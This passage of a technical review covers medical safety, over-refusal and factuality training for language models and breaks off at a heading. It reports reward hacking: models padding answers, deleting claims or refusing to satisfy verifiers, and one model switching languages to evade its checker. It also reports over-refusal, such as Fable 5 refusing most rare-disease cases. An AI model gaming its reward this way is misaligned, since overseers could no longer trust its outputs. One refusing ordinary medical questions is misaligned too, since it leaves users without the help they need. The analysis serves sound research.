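In one example of the new behavior, a frightened user reports that aircraft are targeting him and putting thoughts into his head. The model takes his fear seriously but tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then leads him through a calming exercise and suggests talking to a friend, a doctor or a crisis line.

OpenAI measured the results in several ways:

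| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired answers in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable answers in automatic tests, before and after the update | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

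The automatic tests exaggerate the improvement. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old version was bound to score low and almost any change would have helped. OpenAI's guides also shaped both the training and the scoring, which makes reward hacking harder to rule out.

The clinicians' ratings, which covered more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations, are better evidence, even though they compared the update with an older model. But the clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 92% is stronger evidence that the model follows OpenAI's guides than that it gives good care. The figures for real use are less certain because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. Some of the improvement may also have come from changes outside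 the model. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a month before the update, announced that OpenAI would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models.

The update did not make the model more truthful in general. On SimpleQA, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small and may be unrelated to the mental health training, but they are a reason to retest factual accuracy after any safety update.

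### Models released in 2026

Developers now usually report both unsafe answers and over-refusal, or declining a request that the model could have answered safely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results for harmful and harmless requests in seven languages. The company tested the model with and without the system prompt from its claude.ai service, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation.

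| Claude Fable 5.1 | Model alone | With claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with an unsafe answer | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |

Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave unsafe answers more often than its recent predecessors, mostly to questions about illegal drugs. In one case, it declined to name a dose for an injection but gave specific details on how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and counts many such answers as failures, even when they discourage drug use. A doctor who works with people who inject drugs might well approve of some of them, since safer injection prevents infections. Anthropic reported a similar problem with Claude Opus 5, whose answers were longer and more detailed than it wanted.

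OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is safer on harmful requests and less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse harmless ones or add needless caveats. Astra also improved at handling conversations about self-harm or violence in which no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI tested a safeguard for such cases that runs outside the model and combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply stricter limits for users under 18 on topics such as eating disorders and emotional reliance.

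The companies ran these tests themselves, and most of the tests leave out the filters that surround a model in ordinary use, which can greatly change the results. Anthropic measured an over-refusal rate of 0.01% for Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, when it tested the model alone. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model through Anthropic's public API, and it refused 17.4% of the exam questions in MedQA. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4%.

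The refused questions were not especially hard. Of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, the three other models all got 215 right. Most of the refused questions were about basic science, such as how a drug works. On RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Fable 5 refused 99.4% of cases. It refused many cases involving children with inherited metabolic disorders but answered more often for adults with autoimmune diseases.

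Nearly all the refusals whose form the researchers describe were empty responses, which suggests a block outside the model, where better safety training can't fix it. Anthropic says its filters for Fable are meant to stop people from developing biological weapons, and a filter may not distinguish a question about how a toxin or an antibody works from one about weapons. Anthropic's documentation describes passing blocked questions to an older model, but Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of this.

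### How common is over-refusal?

Other tests have found far fewer refusals. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. Newer models refused almost none. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench, and 18 of the models refused none. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mainly questions about psychiatric drugs and requests from clinicians about their patients. Fable 5 refused three, so its problem on exam questions doesn't extend to every kind of health question.

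Too little caution can be a bigger problem than too much. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested models with false medical evidence and found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers, even to potentially hazardous questions. The false evidence often misled the models.

Medical safety benchmarks were designed to catch dangerous answers. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024) compares existing benchmarks, including MedSafetyBench (Han and colleagues, 2024), before introducing its own, and it found that models had improved more in accuracy than in safety. A newer benchmark, PatientSafetyBench, is closer to what patients ask. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes it as 466 short patient questions in five categories: dangerous advice, overconfident diagnosis, unlicensed practice of medicine, misinformation and discrimination. Each question stands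 alone, so the benchmark can't test whether a model notices a risk that builds up over a long conversation, which OpenAI's newer tests try to measure.

Another weakness of a test that scores only harm is that a model can do well by refusing everything. Including harmless questions on the same topics would expose this. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on paired harmful and harmless instructions for a robot that looks after patients. The models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Models that refused more harmless instructions were not noticeably better at avoiding dangerous ones.

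For a single model, though, preventing more unsafe answers can still mean more needless refusals. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 imply that if 1% of a million sensitive requests were harmful, the system prompt would prevent about 490 unsafe answers and cause about 3,400 needless refusals, or about seven for every unsafe answer prevented. If 10% were harmful, it would prevent about 4,900 unsafe answers and cause about 3,100 needless refusals.

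The case for accepting those refusals is that an unsafe answer can lead to a death, while most people who get a refusal can ask someone else. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even if the model failed only 1% of them, that would be about 15 people a week for every million users.

The argument against refusing is that it also does harm, which is harder to see. A suspect may give a damaging interview because nobody told him he could have a lawyer. People who can't afford a professional have the fewest alternatives, and some will turn to a forum with worse advice. None of the studies above followed people after a refusal, so it is unclear how often refusals cause such harm.

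Safe completions ease the conflict because the model can be useful without answering in full, but they also make over-refusal harder to measure. *HealMed* counted a response as a refusal only when the model declined outright and gave no useful information. That definition is reasonable, but it would miss a case where a nurse needs a dose and gets a helpline number instead. To catch such cases, clinicians and lawyers would have to judge whether each partial answer left out information the model could safely have given.

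## Training a model to say that it does not know

A model may also decline a harmless question because it lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer it. This is called abstention, and it is sometimes the only correct response, as when a lawyer asks for opinions by a judge who never existed. RL that rewards correct final answers can teach a model not to abstain, as it did with the unsolvable mathematics problems, because abstaining earned no more reward than a wrong answer.

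### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most language model benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so even an unlikely guess at a patient's rare disease has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better on average when a search finds nothing conclusive.

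The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data and methods and to decide which model to release, so a model that guesses has an advantage at each step.

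Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare two models on SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains more often and makes far fewer errors.

The wrong guesses start in pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. For these facts, the researchers prove that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This doesn't explain invented references so well, since most publications turn up in many places. The researchers suggest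 that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Telling a model to abstain when it does not know the answer is often not enough. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### A threshold for answering

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer scores 1, abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

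$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)\,t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$.

With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2). If a model is 60% sure that two drugs interact, its expected score for answering is $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$, so it should say that it doesn't know. If it is 80% sure, the expected score is 0.2 and it should answer. Setting $t$ to 0 restores ordinary scoring, and setting it to 0.9 raises the penalty for an error to 9 points.

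The right threshold varies across medicine. For general information about a cold remedy, 0.75 may be reasonable. In triage, which assesses how urgently someone needs care, the threshold should depend on the answer. Sending a person with chest pain to hospital unnecessarily wastes an evening, but wrongly telling him to wait until Monday could kill him. A model might need to be 99% sure before it advises waiting, which corresponds to a penalty of 99 points for a wrong answer. Saying "I don't know" would leave him without advice, so a model in doubt should send him to a doctor. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious.

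One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question or system prompt, so that the same model can answer more readily in one setting and decline more often in another. A hospital could do this, though it would have to set the penalty before seeing the questions. Members of the public almost never specify one when they ask about a rash.

### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. This is higher than the reward for abstaining only when $p$ is more than 50%.

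The training method is GRPO. If the model responds to a question twice, once with a wrong answer and once with "I don't know", a binary reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else gives both −1. Both advantages are then zero, and the model learns nothing. With the three-valued reward, the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. In larger groups, abstaining gets a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, so the group roughly estimates the model's chance of being right. Wei and colleagues say that one correct answer in the group is enough to penalize abstention, but their formula doesn't support this.

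They trained small Llama and Qwen models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on CRAG's test questions, with retrieved documents:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

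With the three-valued reward, the model gave about 4 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than with the binary reward, and 20 fewer wrong ones. Averaged over CRAG and three other sets of questions, it gave 8 fewer correct answers and 29 fewer wrong ones. Without documents, the binary reward raised the average share of wrong answers from 53% to 63%, while the three-valued reward cut it to 21% and left accuracy almost unchanged. This comparison is the best direct evidence for the guessing argument, since the two versions differ only in their reward.

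The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. If it is $a$, answering pays when $2p-1>a$, so the implied threshold is $(1+a)/2$.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the best reward for abstaining is 0 and that +0.5 makes the model abstain too often. But they judge this by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which favors answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, the model trained with +0.5 scores 3.1 points per 100 questions and the model trained with 0 scores −1.6, which is worse than abstaining every time.

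Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 prevented fewer than four wrong answers but lost about six correct ones. That trade-off would be bad for general health information but possibly good for drug doses.

### When models abstain too much

Another method in the same study, R-Tuning, made a model abstain far too often. R-Tuning relabels unknown facts as "I don't know" and then applies SFT, much as Gekhman and colleagues did. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the resulting model abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, although it had got 83.0% right before this training. It had apparently learned to abstain on unfamiliar kinds of questions, including ones it could answer. The TruthRL model got 84.6% right and abstained on only 2.7%.

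RL may be safer because it compares abstention with the model's current answers throughout training. When Wei and colleagues supplemented the three-valued reward with fixed labels for what the model didn't know, the results got slightly worse on average. They think this is because the labels went out of date as the model improved.

They give medicine and law as reasons for training models this way, but their test questions cover general knowledge and mathematics. A model might abstain when it should on questions about film directors and still be overconfident about drug interactions, where its training data contains many plausible but conflicting statements.

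### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model that only answers or abstains doesn't reveal whether it was 55% or 95% sure. One can instead have it state its confidence and reward it with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score for stating the true chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add such a rule, the Brier score, to the usual reward for correctness. If $v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

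$$R=v-(q-v)^2$$

A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 if the model was 90% confident and −0.04 if it was 20% confident. When the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is highest when the model's confidence $q$ equals $p$, and that maximum is $p^2$. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

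Some proper scoring rules lack this second property. With a logarithmic rule in place of the Brier score, a model that is 60% sure of its answer has an expected reward of about −0.07, but it could get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic rule, but it asks for confidence in an answer the model has already given, which should remove this incentive.

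Stated confidence also gets around the problem of choosing one threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages a threshold reward over all values of $t$. To see the result, take the equivalent scoring in which a correct answer earns 1, abstention earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model answers whenever $q$ is above $t$, its average reward is

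$$\int_0^q v\,dt+\int_q^1 t\,dt=\tfrac12\left[1+v-(q-v)^2\right]$$

This is the reward that Damani and colleagues use, apart from a constant and a change of scale. Training on stated confidence therefore prepares a model for every threshold at once. A hospital could later show answers about diet when the model's confidence is at least 60%, and answers about doses only when it is at least 95%.

That works only if the stated numbers are accurate. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, and removed some of the necessary documents. Their model was 62.1% accurate, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points for their model and 37 for the other. A model that was 63% accurate and always claimed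 to be certain would also have a gap of 37 points.

On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points with the new reward, 46 with the ordinary one and 40 before training. So the improvement partly carried over to unfamiliar questions, but a 95% cutoff would mean little with a 21-point gap.

A perfectly calibrated model may still give its right and wrong answers the same confidence. A model that stated 62% confidence every time would have had almost no calibration gap on HotpotQA, but users would have learned nothing about which answers to trust. When one correct and one wrong answer were picked at random, the new model's confidence was higher for the correct one about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the ordinary model. Even with the new model, many wrong answers would still pass any useful confidence threshold.

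*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score and also uses the confidence that a model expresses while it reasons. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score to fine-tune the model without RL, directly adjusting the probability of each confidence value the model could state. All these methods require a way to check whether an answer was right, so in medicine they are easiest to apply to exam questions and hardest to apply where physicians disagree.

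### Error rates of frontier models

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA's 4,326 short questions, one of which asks when Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. They also tried a check that needs no training, in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they are inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores, so each could be off by about a percentage point.

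| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, with the check | Abstained, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 20% | 46% |

These models date from the second half of 2025 and all have successors. The researchers, most of them from OpenAI, used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison between companies. Still, the ranking in the table depends heavily on the scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 is 12 points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4 in accuracy, but it scores higher than both if each wrong answer loses a point.

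The check reduced errors in all four models, but each model also gave between 3 and 13 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. Because of that drop, a company that advertises accuracy has a reason to leave the check out.

The researchers then stated the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering. Error rates on common medical questions could be much lower than on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, but a 3-point penalty is modest for a mistake such as a wrong dose.

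### From short questions to long advice

Medical and legal advice contains many claims, and it is unclear whether a confidence threshold should apply to each claim or to the whole answer. Kalai and colleagues' framework can handle long answers by counting any answer with a falsehood as wrong, though they say it would be natural to consider the number of errors. Suppose a reply makes ten independent claims and the model is 95% sure of each. The chance that all ten are right is about 60%, so if the whole reply must meet a 75% threshold, the model should not answer, even though most of the claims are probably correct.

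Leaving out the doubtful claims is a better approach, and the researchers want models to give the most useful response that meets the threshold. But a doubtful claim can be the one a patient most needs. If there is a 30% chance that a new medicine interacts with her blood pressure tablets, the model should tell her and suggest that she ask a pharmacist.

Wang and colleagues, whose training for long answers also made them shorter, report that caution learned on short questions carries over. Their reward for short questions was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so abstaining earns more on average only when the model's chance of being right is below 10%. Even so, the share of SimpleQA questions that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got wrong fell from 70.6% to 13.0%. The share it got right fell from 2.7% to 1.8%, so after training it abstained on about 85%.

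The researchers plot a training run for a different model, which became cautious quickly. Its wrong answers dropped sharply in the first 40 steps, while its accuracy started to climb only later.

The trained Qwen3 declined about 30% of requests to write biographies. The researchers attribute this to its training on short questions. But they also trained it on long answers, with a reward that required every claim to be supported, and a refusal may have met that requirement because it made no claims. Their test counted refusals as error-free. The share of error-free responses rose from 5% to 44%, and refusals may account for roughly 30 of those 44 points. If medical training had the same effect, people with rare diseases would probably get the fewest answers.

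## Checking each claim against sources during training

FactTune ran its claim verifier before training, so it couldn't catch mistakes the model began making during training. In 2025 several teams moved the verifier inside the RL loop, where it checks each new answer and its verdicts become part of the reward. This takes a lot of computation, since one round of training can produce thousands of claims. Each claim is also another chance for the model to come across an error in the verifier's judgment.

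### Two ways around a simple penalty

The obvious reward subtracts the share of claims that the verifier couldn't support:

$$R=R_{\text{task}}-\alpha\,\frac{N_{\text{unsupported}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ measures other aspects of the answer's quality, for instance with a rubric, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Baichuan-M3* describes two ways a model can exploit this formula.

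Suppose an answer about high blood pressure makes ten claims, two of them unsupported. With $\alpha=1$ the penalty is 0.2. If the model adds ten true but useless statements, such as "the heart pumps blood", the penalty falls to 0.1 even though both unsupported claims remain. The model can also lower the penalty by deleting claims. Developers want it to delete the two unsupported ones, but deleting every claim that might fail the check lowers the penalty just as much, and one of those claims could be a warning about a drug interaction. An answer that only tells the patient to see a doctor makes no factual claims, so it gets no penalty.

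### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, proposed a stricter rule in October 2025. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward gives an answer 1 if the verifier finds no error in it and 0 otherwise:

1. The researchers collect real requests to OpenAI's chatbots that call for facts. For each one they search the web, using the chatbot's original answer as the query, and store up to ten pages.
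2. During training the model writes eight answers to each request, and a search program picks the eight stored passages most relevant to each answer.
3. Another language model reads the whole answer alongside those passages and looks for contradictions. A single one reduces the reward to 0.

Reading the answer as a whole, without first splitting it into claims, makes training two to four times faster.

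With this all-or-nothing reward, the model no longer gains by padding its answers with true claims. Extra true claims can't make up for an error, and each one added to a correct answer is another chance to be wrong. The disadvantage is that an answer with one small error gets the same reward as one with a dozen serious errors. If all eight answers to a request contain at least one error, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO.

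Starting from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the researchers compared this reward with several other kinds of training. The graded reward in the table comes from VeriScore, which checks each claim separately. AlpacaEval is a general test of how often a language model rates the trained model's answers above those of a reference model.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval |
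|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT on the most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO on factual pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| RL, overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| RL, graded factuality | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| RL, all-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Both factuality rewards worked much better than SFT or DPO, whose training examples came from the untrained model and still contained some of its errors. In long answers, the all-or-nothing reward beat the graded one by only three points, although the gap was nine points for a 4-billion-parameter model. The two rewards differed more in general quality. With the graded reward, the padding problem recurred, and the model drifted towards vague, trivially true statements and correct facts that nobody had asked for.

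Discrete scores alone don't prevent this drop in general quality. Quality still fell when the researchers turned the graded score into a pass or fail at 50%, and when the whole-answer verifier gave marks from 0 to 10. Judging the answer as a whole and allowing no partial credit seem to work only together.

### What stops the model from saying nothing?

The all-or-nothing reward is weaker against the second exploit. A correct answer and "I don't know" both earn 1, so a model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average by answering and 1 by declining. The reward alone therefore favors declining whenever the model is less than certain, and only the KL penalty discourages this.

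When Chen and colleagues gave that penalty a weight of 0.001, a model earned its rewards by writing very short, uninformative answers. Raising the weight to 0.003 stopped this. But the 8-billion-parameter model in the table also trained with a weight of 0.001 and kept its AlpacaEval score. The right weight therefore seems to differ between models, and developers have to find it by trial and error.

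With the right balance, the larger model's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims therefore fell from 21 per biography to about 5. On PopQA, a set of short questions that includes many about obscure subjects, the model declined to answer 55% of the questions and got 40% of the rest right, compared with 22% before training. When told to guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not lost knowledge.

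More worryingly for medicine, the verifier checks only for contradictions, so a claim passes if the stored pages don't mention it. Few web pages deny the existence of "Penmerol", the invented drug in Kim and colleagues' example, so an answer recommending it could well earn full marks. The test of long answers required evidence for each claim, and the large improvement there suggests that the model did not rely much on this loophole, at least for biographies and other encyclopedic topics.

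An outside team, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), got much weaker results in *Only Say What You Know*. They trained several models with both rewards and scored them on five sets of long answers. The score combines the share of claims that are correct with the number of correct claims, so a model can't raise it just by saying less.

| Model | Untrained | Graded reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
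| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The stricter score doesn't explain the missing gains. If the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 had kept its correct claims and dropped three quarters of its false ones, as in the original study, its score on biographies should have risen sharply, but it only went from 39.9 to 40.1. The two teams may have used different training requests or settings. Luo and colleagues also had less reason to tune these rewards, because they were testing them as competitors to their own method. Their method has the model label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and use only the reliable steps in its answer. It raised the same model's overall score to 70.6.

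### Baichuan-M3's claim verifier

Baichuan kept a graded penalty and tried to make it harder to exploit. The company used two automatic graders to train M3, its 235-billion-parameter model from February 2026, to give health advice. One grader applied the company's changing rubrics, and the other checked facts.

The fact check starts by splitting the answer into claims that make sense on their own. This step replaces pronouns with names, removes repeated claims, and ignores the wrong options that a model mentions while working through an exam question. GPT-5 does this well but too slowly for training, so Baichuan fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The small model found 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found, compared with 30% before fine-tuning. A version four times as large was hardly better. Training therefore doesn't penalize false claims among the 27% that the small model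 misses.

A second model then searches clinical guidelines and other medical sources for evidence on each claim. It can search repeatedly and decides when it has enough evidence to call the claim supported, refuted or uncertain. A live search is more likely to find a recent guideline than a search of a fixed set of stored pages.

Searching for every claim would be far too slow, so Baichuan stores each verdict and reuses it when a new claim is identical or close enough in meaning. This works because different answers to the same question repeat many of the same claims in other words. As the store grew, the share of claims it covered rose from under 40% to about 80%, and Baichuan says this cut outside searches by about 85%.

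The matching compares meanings in the same way as retrieval, so it can treat two claims that differ only in a dose as the same, as *Baichuan-M3* acknowledges. If one answer correctly gives a painkiller's daily limit as 4 grams and another gives it as 8, the system could reuse the verdict "supported" for the second. This is a bad error in a medical system because the wrong dose could kill someone.

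### Weighting the claims

According to the company, the next step corrects for such mistakes. The system groups claims with similar meanings, keeps one from each group, and gives it a weight $w_k$, which is its greatest similarity to any sentence in the answer. With $b_k$ equal to 1 if the verdict on claim $k$ is refuted or uncertain and 0 if it is supported, the factuality term is

$$R_{\text{fact}}=-\frac{\sum_k w_k b_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

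Grouping stops the model from diluting an error by repeating one true statement in different words. But it relies on the same kind of similarity as the stored verdicts, so it probably wouldn't separate a claim of 4 grams from a claim of 8. It could put both in one group and check only one.

Baichuan intends the weights to penalize errors in central claims more than errors in marginal ones, but the formula measures how closely a claim resembles a sentence in the answer, not how much it matters to the patient. "The heart pumps blood", as a sentence of its own, would get nearly the maximum weight. A wrong dose in the middle of a long sentence about three drugs might get less. Ten different trivial truths would still dilute the penalty, because they belong to ten different groups.

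### A penalty that depends on quality

The final step decides how much of the penalty applies. Baichuan worried that a constant penalty would make the model timid before it had learned to give good advice, so it multiplies the penalty by a gate $\lambda$ that opens as the task reward rises:

$$R=R_{\text{task}}+\lambda R_{\text{fact}},\qquad \lambda=\sigma\!\left(10\cdot\frac{R_{\text{task}}-0.85}{0.2}\right)$$

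The penalty almost disappears when the task reward is below 0.75 and applies almost in full when it is above 0.95. MedAgent-R1's gate worked in the opposite order, with an answer having to pass the evidence check before it got credit for being correct.

The totals below show a side effect of the gate for answers with a factuality term of −0.2, meaning that a fifth of their claims, by weight, fail the check. The totals are calculated from Baichuan's published constants and do not come from its report.

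| Task reward | Share of penalty applied | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.7% | 0.749 |
| 0.80 | 7.6% | 0.785 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 92.4% | 0.715 |
| 0.95 | 99.3% | 0.751 |
| 1.00 | 99.9% | 0.800 |

An answer with a task reward of 0.80 gets a higher total reward than one with 0.90, although both have the same share of bad claims. GRPO would then train the model towards the less helpful answer. The second answer would need a task reward of about 0.985 to beat the first without removing any bad claims.

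This can happen only if more than 8% of the weighted claims fail. The slope of the total reward is $1+50\lambda(1-\lambda)R_{\text{fact}}$, and $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is at most 0.25, so the slope can be negative only if $R_{\text{fact}}$ is below −0.08. The problem should therefore fade as errors become rarer. Without the factuality training, 8.3% of M3's claims were refuted or uncertain in Baichuan's main test, so some answers were certainly over the limit.

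The gate's effect on answers with lower task rewards may matter more. An answer with a task reward of 0.70 loses almost nothing even if a third of its claims are false. The model is also likely to invent many claims on questions where it can't yet score well, perhaps those about rare diseases, and the gate switches off the penalty for those answers.

To see what each part of its method contributes, Baichuan compared three versions of the reward from the same starting point. With the task reward alone, the HealthBench score reached about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to 0.08. The simple penalty lowered the hallucination rate but badly damaged the HealthBench score. The full method brought the hallucination rate down to about 0.035 and kept the HealthBench score near 0.665.

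This is good evidence that the full method beats a simple penalty. It provides little evidence about the reversed ordering, because the weights and the gate changed together and the results are averages over many answers. A direct test would be to vary the gate's constants and check whether answers with many errors cluster at a task reward of about 0.81, where the total reaches a local peak.

### Did false claims become rarer?

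For the finished model, Baichuan reports these results:

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| M3 without factuality training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning setting | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

Factuality training roughly halved both refuted and uncertain claims and lowered the HealthBench score by about one point. Baichuan claims the lowest hallucination rate of the models it compared, at 3.5%, counting each uncertain claim as half a hallucination. GPT-5.2's rate was about 3.8% by the same measure, but its rate of refuted claims alone was slightly lower.

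Baichuan built the hallucination test itself. The test uses the same kind of verifier as the training did, but GPT-5 extracts the claims and a live search replaces the stored verdicts. Those changes fix the missed claims and the confused doses, but if the model learned to exploit some other weakness in the verifier during training, that weakness could also affect the test. The test also divides by the total number of claims, so adding true but trivial claims would improve the result here too. The figures would be much more convincing with physicians' verdicts on a sample of the claims and the number of claims per answer.

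The rates also look less impressive when counted per answer. In Baichuan's trial, the small claim extractor found an average of about 47 claims per answer. If M3's answers contain a similar number, a rate of 2.45% means roughly one refuted claim in each.

Baichuan also compared M3's false claims with the knowledge the model appeared to have when probed separately. After training, 44.9% of the refuted claims matched errors in the model's own knowledge, a larger share than before. The company concludes that training taught the model to stay within its existing knowledge and added nothing new to it. That is plausible and agrees with the abstention experiments. But the company overstates the result when it says the remaining errors are mostly of this kind, since 44.9% is less than half.

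### Some accurate checkers make poor rewards

A checker can do well on a standard test and still be useless in training. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) put four checkers into the same medical search agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A checker's verdicts could double or cancel the reward for a good answer.

One checker judged claims by the probability that Meditron, a medical language model, gave to each verdict. It labelled over 97% of claims neutral, so its verdicts hardly changed the reward. A checker based on GPT-4o-mini gave much clearer verdicts, but the model being trained exploited them. Asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, it replied with a single 85-character sentence, which the checker approved. When the researchers penalized short answers, the model stopped searching for evidence. It later switched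 to languages other than English, which the checker's English instructions didn't cover.

The researchers recommend a small classifier trained on clinical text, which judged 54% of claims to be supported, compared with 86% for GPT-4o-mini. They argue that its more moderate verdicts produced better answers, but the evidence is thin. On similarity to physicians' reference answers, the model trained with the classifier scored 0.600 and the one trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 0.591, but the model whose checker had called nearly everything neutral scored 0.599. The checkers therefore probably had little effect on that measure. The shortcuts are a more useful finding because they show that a high rate of supported claims can be a warning sign.

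### MARCH

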